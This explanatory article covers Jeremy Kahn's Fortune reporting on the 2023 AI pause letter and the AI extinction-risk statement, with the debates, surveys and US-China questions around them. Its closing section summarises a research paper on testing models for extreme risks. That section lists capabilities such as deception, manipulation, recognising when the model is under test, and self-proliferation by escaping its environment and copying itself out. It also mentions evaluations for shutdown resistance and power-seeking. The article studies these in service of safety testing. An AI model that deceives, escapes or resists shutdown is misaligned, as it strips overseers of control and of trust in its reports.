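# Jeremy Kahn's reporting on the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction-risk statement

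## The two warnings of 2023 and the reporter who covered them

In the spring of 2023, two American non-profit organisations published warnings about artificial intelligence. In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Well-known AI researchers signed both warnings. Jeremy Kahn covered them for the American business magazine Fortune.

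Kahn is Fortune's AI editor and the lead author of its AI newsletter, Eye on A.I. According to his staff biography, Fortune's *Jeremy Kahn*, he returned to the magazine in 2019 after eight years at Bloomberg, works from London, and published a book, *Mastering AI*, in July 2024. An older biography, World Media Group's *Jeremy Kahn*, calls him a senior writer, so he may not yet have been an editor when he wrote his 2023 pieces.

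Kahn's news reports should be read separately from his newsletter, Eye on A.I., where he writes in the first person and takes positions. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported the pause letter on 29 March. He described its demands, quoted other people's reactions and gave no verdict beyond pointing out a few gaps in the text. In the 26 May newsletter, *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, Kahn (2023) wrote of the dispute over extinction, "I am not sure who is right here," then argued that even a small chance of it justified having some people work on prevention. Other Fortune journalists also wrote about the warnings. David Meyer (2023), not Kahn, wrote the sceptical *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, which compares the two documents.

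### Foundation models, AGI and existential risk

Both warnings grew out of the rapid progress of foundation models. These are large models that developers train on broad data, mostly text, images and video from the internet, and that can then do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. In his March report, Kahn listed ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chat and Google's Bard as products that run on such models. Training is the expensive stage and requires many specialised chips. A halt to training leaves existing products on the market and delays only the next model, and in 2023 very few companies could build one better than the best then available.

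Several of those companies hoped to reach artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Kahn defines as AI that could perform any cognitive task as well as a person. Other writers define it differently. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) required only human-level performance or better at a wide variety of tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. The Future of Life Institute has written of systems that compete with humanity's best at almost any task, which is a much higher standard. A model with the abilities of a competent graduate would meet some of these definitions and fall well short of others, so forecasts of when AGI will arrive are hard to compare. Superintelligence is a higher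 standard than any of these and means AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all fields.

An existential risk is a risk that something drives humanity extinct or permanently ruins its prospects. A future in which people survive but lose control of their civilisation for good would also count. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) reconstructs the usual argument that AI poses such a risk. The first premise is that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take over the world, and could do so fairly soon. The second is that unless developers take care to align such a machine with human values, it may acquire quite different aims and put them ahead of human welfare. The argument doesn't require the machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Most of the disagreement is about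 how soon people could build such a machine and how likely it is to acquire harmful goals.

### The pause letter

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its staff drafted the pause letter after consulting the heads of several AI-focused organisations and AI experts including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute invited them to sign, according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

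The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's days-old and newest language model, for at least six months. The letter contains no measure of power. Nine days after the letter's date, the institute explained in its FAQs that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. OpenAI had not released even basic technical information about GPT-4, so anyone outside the company would have had to estimate the threshold.

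The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors. Kahn pointed out in his report that the institute offered no method of verification. It wanted everyone included because it believed that the labs would like to pause but feared losing ground to one another, and that a shared public commitment would ease this pressure. If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, it said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

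The signatories also had a programme for the interval. Labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts to audit compliance, and the protocols were to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Work on existing models could go on, and the institute wanted more of it to go into making them accurate, interpretable and robust. Developers were meanwhile to help policymakers speed up regulation. The Future of Life Institute listed what it thought the minimum:

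- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight of highly capable systems and tracking of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption

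The institute admitted in its FAQs that six months would not have been enough for all this. Six months was the minimum, and the letter has no test for ending the pause. In the letter, the institute also states a broader principle, that labs should develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Taken literally, that principle could have justified a much longer halt.

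The institute supported its case by citing OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power behind new models. The institute wrote that "that point is now."

Counts of the pause letter's signatures differ. Kahn reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, put the figure above 30,000, yet the Future of Life Institute's own copy of 5 May shows 27,565. Someone had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, and pranksters had added false names, so a clean-up of the list may explain the drop. The institute's web page later showed 31,810. A figure of 50,000 also circulated that spring, but the safest wording is "more than 30,000", used by Aguirre (2024) in *The Pause Letter*.

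### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, does research and advocacy on societal-scale risks from AI. Its *Statement on AI Risk* reads in full: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed the 22-word statement by the day of its release, and the center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

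The signatories agreed only that AI poses a risk of extinction and that reducing it belongs among the world's priorities. The sentence they signed contains no probability, no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no policy demands on companies or governments. They said that AI and nuclear weapons deserve attention side by side, but not that the two are equally dangerous. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went a little further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

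The Center for AI Safety wrote in a short preamble that it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, because people found it difficult to voice such concerns. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously, meaning that each expert would know that the others were worried, and know that the others knew it too. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that many people in the industry had expressed these fears only in private, and called the statement a "coming-out".

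The statement deliberately omitted policy proposals. Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who agreed about the general danger but disagreed about specific risks or remedies, and he thought a long list of interventions would have diluted the message. He told Kahn he hoped the statement would prompt more thought about policies that could reduce the risks, and Meyer's article included the remark.

### Signing one and refusing the other

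People who signed the pause letter endorsed an action, while those who signed the extinction statement endorsed a judgement about how serious a danger is. The Center for AI Safety later drew much the same contrast in its newsletter, *AISN 65 Measuring Automation and Superintelligence*, describing its own statement as an attempt to establish consensus about risk and the institute's letter as a call for a training pause.

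Someone can, without contradiction, believe that AI could end humanity and decline to support a six-month pause, for instance because they doubt it would reduce the danger. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter. A person who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may also want AI companies to slow down, because of propaganda, lost jobs, or the speed at which untested products reach the public.

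There is some evidence that many early signatories of the pause letter thought along these lines. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 of them, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of an actual six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One of them, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small, and the people who answered may differ from those who did not, but it is enough to show that the number of names on the letter is a poor estimate of how many experts feared extinction.

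### The AI ethics and AI safety camps

Researchers who worry about AI's effects on society fall roughly into two camps. The AI ethics camp prioritises the harms of existing systems, such as bias, misinformation, invasion of privacy and exploited labour, while the AI safety camp prioritises the danger that people will lose control of more capable future systems. Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, thinks the camps differ mainly in emphasis. He also advises against the common labels "near-term" and "long-term", since many safety researchers now expect the decisive advances within years.

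The camps also tend to explain failure differently. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, a safety researcher is likely to ask whether its developers gave it the wrong objective, and how they could specify or supervise it better. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose past decisions supplied the data, who profits from the program, and whether the employer should be using it at all. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this as a contrast between a problem of control and a problem of justice. They trace the safety camp to Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical writing about superintelligence, and the ethics camp to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

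The two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. However, their sorting relied on keywords, and it classed 51% of the authors with two or more papers as mixed, which suggests that the camps are not entirely separate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model score how far each of some 3,500 papers engaged with the other camp. About 95% showed no real engagement, and only 32 were openly confrontational. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the camps share some concerns, including transparency and weak governance.

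The pause letter reflects the concerns of both camps. The institute asked about propaganda and the automation of jobs before turning to nonhuman minds and loss of control, and the letter's first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper from the ethics camp, alongside Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The extinction statement mentions only the kind of danger that concerns the safety camp. In the press release, however, Hendrycks listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and urged industry and governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

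## March 2023: the pause letter and the objections to it

Kahn published his news report at 6:34 a.m. New York time on 29 March. He named seven signatories, starting with Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Two others ran AI companies: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The rest were Evan Sharp of Pinterest, Chris Larsen of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and Bengio, the only academic. Kahn also noted that Musk had cofounded OpenAI, been its largest early donor, left its board in 2018, and since criticised it for taking billions from Microsoft.

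Kahn noted that the institute had not defined the "power" of a model. He offered a partial answer: capability had tended to rise with a model's size and with the number of specialised chips needed to train it. Two days later, the institute gave a similar answer in its FAQs. Kahn also noted that the letter gave no method of verification and did not name the outside experts who were to oversee the safety protocols.

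Kahn did not quote any of the signatories. He relied on the text of the letter for their reasons, but it was a poor guide to them. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist who signed early, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought both the letter's request and the reasons it gave were wrong. He signed because he expected the other signatories to give the letter public impact.

All the outside comment in the report came from people who had not signed, and Kahn added it in an update later that day. A spokesperson for Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI researchers founded, told Fortune it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate different approaches" to safety, which neither endorsed the pause nor rejected it. The other three comments came from Twitter:

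- Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning who runs the computer-vision company Landing AI, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He pointed to new uses of AI in education, healthcare and food, and saw no realistic way to enforce a halt without governments.
- Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and a co-author of the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, thought the letter fed the hype about AI. The risks, she wrote, had "never been about 'too powerful A.I.'" She listed concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments.
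- Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to benefit the companies it was supposed to regulate. He worried about existing models making costly or dangerous mistakes once companies connected them to the internet.

Kahn's summary makes Narayanan sound more dismissive of long-term dangers than he was. In another tweet, which Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the letter's questions about losing control "valid long-term concerns" that people had repeatedly used to divert attention from present harms.

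Two days later Kahn (2023), in *Everyone wants better A.I. governance*, a special edition of his newsletter, sorted the criticism into five overlapping groups. He mentioned that Meyer had drawn up a different list the day before. Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, had no separate entry for Musk or for rival companies' motives, but included one for business reality. There he quoted Tim Hwang, the chief executive of the data company FiscalNote, who thought it impractical to tell a whole industry to stop making money.

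### Musk and the commercial motive

Musk's name brought the letter much coverage and made it easy to dismiss. Critics pointed out that he had opposed government regulation of Tesla and now wanted it for a product he did not make, from a lab he had abandoned, apparently in part because he could not run it. Kahn neither named these critics nor rebutted them, and he doubted that having Musk as lead signatory was the Future of Life Institute's smartest move. The institute's FAQs contain no reply on the subject. Its 5 May copy of the letter lists Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman above Musk. Unless the order had changed since March, headline writers, including Fortune's, did much to make him the face of the letter.

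Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Kahn left this out, though it would have helped the critics. It is a good reason to read the institute's claims with care, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4's successors would be dangerous.

Some critics also complained that certain signatories wanted the leading companies to stop so that they themselves could catch up. Mostaque had complained about the advantage that Microsoft, Google and their partners got from their huge stocks of chips, and Musk had talked of starting a lab to compete with OpenAI. Kahn again named no critic and did not answer the complaint.

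The letter's terms lend the complaint some support, because a cap at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while weaker competitors caught up. But Mostaque's conduct does not fit the complaint well. Within hours of publication, he wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea and that he had signed in favour of transparency and coordination, ForkLog reported. The Future of Life Institute also counted more than 1,500 professors among the signatories, and presumably few of them had a rival model to sell.

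### Would China have agreed?

Kahn did not say who argued that only Western companies would observe a moratorium, but the argument had many advocates. Meyer quoted the technology investor Daniel Petre, who saw "no way" that the Chinese or the Russians would stop. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* quoted Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, an industry-funded think tank, who argued against "allowing China to gain an advantage".

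Kahn gave his longest answer to the objection that a pause would let China pull ahead. He granted that advanced AI matters for national security but doubted that six months would let Chinese researchers reach a major breakthrough first, because Chinese companies had so far been "fast followers" of mostly American work. He added that China might agree to a moratorium, either because it knew it was falling behind or because it feared the harm as much as anyone. The Future of Life Institute similarly argued in its FAQs that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system that they may be unable to control.

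Chinese developers have since come much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between Chinese and American models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Benchmark percentages are hard to convert into time, but Mozilla tried to do so for models whose weights anyone can download. It placed the Chinese ones about four months behind the leading American models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

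"Fast followers" is therefore still a fair description of Chinese AI companies overall. The claim that they have not jumped ahead now needs an exception, because Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming work over many steps. Moonshot AI has claimed that its Kimi K3 performs about as well as the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), the analyst Chris McGuire called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but cited a joint assessment by the American and British governments as evidence against the company's claim.

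The smaller gap is a bigger problem for the conclusion that Kahn and the institute drew. If Chinese labs are four months behind and keep their pace, a six-month halt in the United States alone would give them time to catch up and perhaps pull ahead. The argument could rest on the length of the lag in 2023, but in 2026 it has to rest on how Chinese labs follow American ones.

One way they do it is distillation, in which developers train a smaller "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's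 o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation leaves developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever is ahead.

If distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed, as an American official told Reuters, a version of Kahn's answer still holds. During a pause, Chinese developers could keep learning from American models already on the market and approach their level, but they would have no newer American models to learn from. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disputed the official's view and said distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more those other advances matter, the more likely it is that a halt in America would let Chinese developers take the lead. Reuters' documents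 show that distillation is common, but not how much of the progress it explains. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) described prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

Kahn's suggestion that China might agree looks more plausible now than it did then. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the letter, though he did not speak for his government. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for human control of AI and cooperation on safety, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global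 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. However, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of these agreements limits the training of models. Xi also had little to lose by saying what he did, since, as Kahn saw in 2023, the country that is behind has the most to gain from a moratorium. Still, the American president was the one rejecting global rules that year, so "China will never agree" is an odd summary of it.

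### Hype and present harms

Kahn attributed the fourth objection mainly to the AI ethics camp. He wrote that its members broadly agreed with the letter's call for quick regulation but "vehemently dislike the letter's framing". They wanted regulators to deal with existing systems first, and the concerns Kahn listed included the unpaid use of artists' work and the electricity that large models consume. Most of them believed that AGI was impossible, or at least that building ever larger GPT models would not achieve it.

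Bender and her co-authors, including Timnit Gebru, a former co-head of AI ethics at Google, wrote in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the harms exist now and result from the acts of people and corporations that deploy automated systems. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the Stochastic Parrots paper, which the institute had cited, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

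Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor set out the most detailed version of this objection in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that the institute had focused on the wrong form of each. On misinformation, they thought propagandists could already produce falsehoods easily but had trouble distributing them, and they worried more about people trusting a machine's mistakes. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41. On work, they expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies well before it replaced everyone. On safety, they pointed to chatbots that already leaked confidential details and assistants that hackers might turn against their users.

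Kapoor and Narayanan also made two arguments about the pause itself. First, they said that stopping new development "does nothing to redress the harms of already deployed models." Second, they argued that containment, which can work for nuclear weapons, suits language models badly because they are far cheaper to build and the knowledge is widespread; a 4-gigabyte model already ran on a 2020 laptop. Later events support the second argument in one respect: Moonshot has posted the weights of Kimi K3 for anyone to use, and a pause cannot recall a model after its release. But a GPT-3-class model running on a laptop did not show that frontier models were beyond control in 2023, when very few companies could train a model stronger than GPT-4.

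They also thought that exaggerating the power of language models helped the companies that sold them and gave those companies an excuse for secrecy. They expected the letter to help the leading companies, while the critics of Musk and Mostaque suspected that it served companies that were behind.

Kahn did not take a side. He called the division between ethics and safety researchers "unfortunate", and he described as conspiratorial the theory that people raise the alarm about extinction to distract the public. The Future of Life Institute replied that it might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It said readers who thought AGI was hype could worry about misuse instead, because researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also propose new biochemical weapons. It called present harms and future risks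 "not mutually exclusive", and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for action by the American consumer regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), on misleading claims about AI.

That is a good reply to the accusation of indifference, but it does not address Kapoor and Narayanan's point about deployed models. The institute in effect conceded that point when it wrote in the same FAQs that the pause would not apply to systems already on the market.

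### Competition and innovation

Kahn named Ng and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as critics who raised the fifth objection. Kahn quoted Ng as saying that government pauses on technologies governments don't understand are "anti-competitive" and "awful innovation policy", but did not reply to the objection himself.

Ng explained his objections more fully in April in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023). He argued that a pause was unworkable unless governments imposed it, which would be worse for competition and innovation. He also argued that a pause would delay valuable products, and that six months would make little difference when he expected AGI to take decades. He thanked Bender for her line-by-line analysis of the letter and Narayanan for his work on overblown fears. The three agreed about hype but little else. Ng wanted something better than GPT-4 as soon as possible,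 whereas Bender had spent two years criticising the rush to ever larger models.

The "anti-competitive" charge is the weakest part of Ng's case. The institute proposed to restrain only the few companies able to train models beyond GPT-4, and smaller competitors could have kept working below that level. His point about lost benefits is stronger. A better model improves every product built on it, so a pause would delay those improvements, even if nobody can measure the loss in advance.

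The institute's FAQs have no entry on competition. On innovation, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted certain recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them, after which biotechnology flourished. Ng rejected the comparison in a conversation with LeCun, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*. He said a new pathogen could plausibly escape from a laboratory and infect people, but he saw no realistic risk of an AI escaping and thought the scenario implausible "for decades or maybe centuries". His argument about innovation therefore depends on that forecast, and anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years will find the Asilomar precedent much more apt.

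In the same conversation, Ng said he would welcome more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding. The institute had asked for most of these in the second half of its letter.

### Kahn's verdict

Kahn ended the newsletter "fairly sympathetic to the overall intention of the open letter". He thought a six-month pause would almost certainly require governments to act together, and he did not think that was likely, "at least not yet". Few people disagreed. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, had responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was not sure there was "a single plug". The companies, except for Anthropic, had mostly ignored the letter. Sam Altman tweeted that a good future with AGI would need the technical ability to align a superintelligence, coordination among the leading efforts, and an effective regulatory framework. Kahn wrote that the institute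 endorsed all three, but he did not expect OpenAI to commit to a pause.

Kahn himself argued that AI companies were racing to release products and to connect language models to the internet, as OpenAI had just done with its ChatGPT plugins. He wrote that "you don't have to believe in AGI" to find this potentially very dangerous and to want governments to force the companies to slow down and adopt better safeguards. In this newsletter, he used "AGI" to mean the superintelligence of science fiction, a higher bar than his usual definition.

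The signatories' accounts of their motives support him. Every signatory Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought the pace of AI development was wrong for the time, including the majority who did not foresee an apocalypse. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, called the companies' methods "bad engineering". Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new way of building bridges would not just put one up and let the public try it.

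But the dangers Kahn named come from releasing products, and the institute asked for a pause in training. OpenAI could have paused training as requested and still kept connecting ChatGPT to more of the internet. His argument supports testing before release, liability and audits, which the institute also wanted, but gives much less support to the six-month halt. It fits better with the position of LeCun, who favoured regulating products and opposed regulating research and development, or of Kapoor and Narayanan, who recommended product-safety and consumer-protection law.

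Kahn's newsletter also reported moves against AI products that people were already using. A non-profit had just complained to the FTC that OpenAI's products were deceptive. The institute identified the non-profit as the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the pause letter. The European Consumer Organisation had called for immediate action on ChatGPT, and as Kahn was about to publish, Italy's privacy regulator temporarily banned the chatbot under existing data-protection law.

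A sceptic about AGI can still argue for a pause in training, but needs the extra premise that a more capable model is dangerous as soon as it exists. Thieves might copy it, or armies might adapt it for war, a use that the computer scientist Phillip Isola told Struckman and Kupiec "seems like a sure thing". Rules on public release would not prevent either. The institute came close to this argument in its FAQs, where it warned that nobody knew the upper limit of these systems' power. Kahn did not make the argument in March, and without it his reasons for slowing the companies down apply only to the products they sell.

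## May 2023: extreme risks and the extinction statement

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a subcommittee of the US Senate that "the regulation of A.I. is essential". He asked for developers and outsiders to test AI systems before release, and for some kind of licensing for systems above a certain level of capability. The same day, Kahn (2023) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed* that this "might be good for us" and was "definitely good for OpenAI".

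Kahn spent most of the newsletter explaining why licensing would be good for OpenAI. The company sold access to proprietary models, and he saw open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, as one of the biggest threats to that business. Developers of open-source models would struggle to get a licence because they cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Kahn concluded that the companies' motive was "not altruism" and expected Anthropic, Microsoft and Google to ask for licensing too. Microsoft backed a new AI agency the following week.

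Altman acknowledged the danger of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape rules that only they can meet, and said he did not want to stop the open-source community. Kahn argued that Altman's threshold for requiring a licence was too low to spare that community. Among the abilities Altman thought should require a licence was influencing a person's political views, and open-source chatbots could already do that, so an exemption for small developers would cover few of them.

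Licensing might benefit the public even though OpenAI has an interest in it. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a prominent critic of deep learning, also favoured it at the hearing. The questions Kahn wished the senators had asked are better evidence of a possible public benefit, because a licensing authority could have insisted on answers. He wanted to know why OpenAI could learn about risks by releasing products and watching people abuse them, when drug and car companies may not. He also asked whether OpenAI would tell a government agency how big GPT-4 was, and why it had let Microsoft build Bing Chat on a version it knew was less safe than ChatGPT's. By May 2025 Altman's emphasis had changed. Fortune (2025) reported that he told senators ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down.

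### Four days before the statement

Kahn began his 26 May newsletter with the sceptics. He wrote that many experts thought extinction too remote to consider, and that some saw talk of it as a "cynical ploy" to hype the companies' products and distract regulators. He called the present harms "numerous and serious" and listed biased systems, data taken without consent, underpaid contractors who label it, secrecy, carbon emissions, and companies using automation to cut jobs and pay. He disputed none of this and argued only that concerns about existential risk were "becoming harder to ignore".

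Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, had just left Google so that he could speak freely. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 had changed his mind, and he now thought that people might stumble into dangerous superintelligence at any time in the next two decades. He still did not support the pause, and told CNN that he had not signed the March letter because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't", as Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*.

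Kahn also saw signs of a grassroots movement. Students had picketed a talk by Altman at University College London, and similar protesters had gathered outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. The students wanted OpenAI to stop pursuing AGI until scientists knew how to make it safe. They thought it especially crazy that Altman carried on after warning that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". The protests show that the fear was spreading, but they don't show that it was justified, and Kahn relied on a survey for that.

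### The 2022 survey

Kahn described a 2022 survey of researchers "in some of the most prominent A.I. labs". He wrote that about half saw a greater than 10% chance that AI's impact would be "extremely bad", which could include human extinction, and that a quarter put the chance at zero.

He got the respondents wrong. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them partial. Authors at these conferences include employees of the big labs, but also many academics.

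Kahn's figures are nearly right. A quarter of respondents did answer zero, and 48% answered at least 10%. The share above 10% was probably smaller, because people like round numbers and many may have answered exactly 10%. Kahn left out the median answer, 5%, which is a better guide to the typical respondent. He also left out that AI Impacts had told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would exist at some point. Someone who doubted that anyone would ever build such machines could still have answered 10%.

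The same people were also hopeful when AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among five outcomes, giving an average of 14% to "extremely bad" and 24% to "extremely good". Answers to two narrower questions show how rough the numbers are. The median chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, but the median chance of this happening through a failure to control AI was 10%. A failure of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the outcome itself. Different respondents answered the two questions, and AI Impacts suggested that the result came from either noise or the tendency to find a more specific story more believable.

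The newest comparable results are from October 2023, when the group asked a larger pool nearly identical questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2023 share in the last row comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers contacted | about 4,271 | about 20,000 |
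| Responses | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Share answering at least 10% | 48% | 38% |

Some of the fall from 48% to 38% may come from the wider pool. Wording also matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the share answering at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% across the 2023 questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but the *FAQ* in which it defended its methods still listed the results as "coming soon".

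The survey's results could be skewed if people who fear AI were more likely to reply. AI Impacts answered that its invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. This is good evidence against such a bias, but it also means that many of the experts had barely considered the question before answering it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that other critics object to the subject itself as a distraction from present harms.

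More recent surveys of experts cover different questions. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. However, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is closer to the pause letter's proposal than to Kahn's question about extinction.

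### Testing models for extreme risks

Kahn spent most of the 26 May newsletter on *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published the day before. The paper proposed that developers test their models for the ability and the inclination to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a war between states. These harms are far short of extinction, so someone who found talk of extinction outlandish could still support the tests.

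They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems and evade detection |
| Deception | Construct believable lies and keep track of what to hide |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs or get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain and use influence among many actors |
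| Weapons acquisition | Get access to existing weapons or help to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems or make their developers much more productive |
| Situational awareness | Tell whether it is in training, under test or in use |
| Self-proliferation | Escape its environment, copy itself out and earn money to buy computing power |

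Kahn thought existing models could already carry out cyberattacks and deceive people, and had early forms of persuasion and planning. He was generous about their ability to carry out cyberattacks, since the definition includes making good decisions inside a network while avoiding its defenders.

Tests for these capabilities show what a model could do if someone misused it or if it pursued harmful goals. Separate "alignment evaluations" look for signs that it would cause harm, such as resisting shutdown or seeking power. Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities alone would be enough to cause extreme harm. Its developer would then need very strong evidence that it behaves as intended, and strong controls against misuse. ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before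 their wider release.

Testing would start before training, with weaker models that might give early warning, and continue at intervals during training. Before release, the developer's staff would test the model, outside researchers would get access, and independent auditors would judge whether it was safe to deploy. Monitoring would continue after release, because users find unexpected uses for a model and developers update it or connect it to new tools. Kahn compared the reporting of incidents to the system for spotting "adverse events" with approved medicines.

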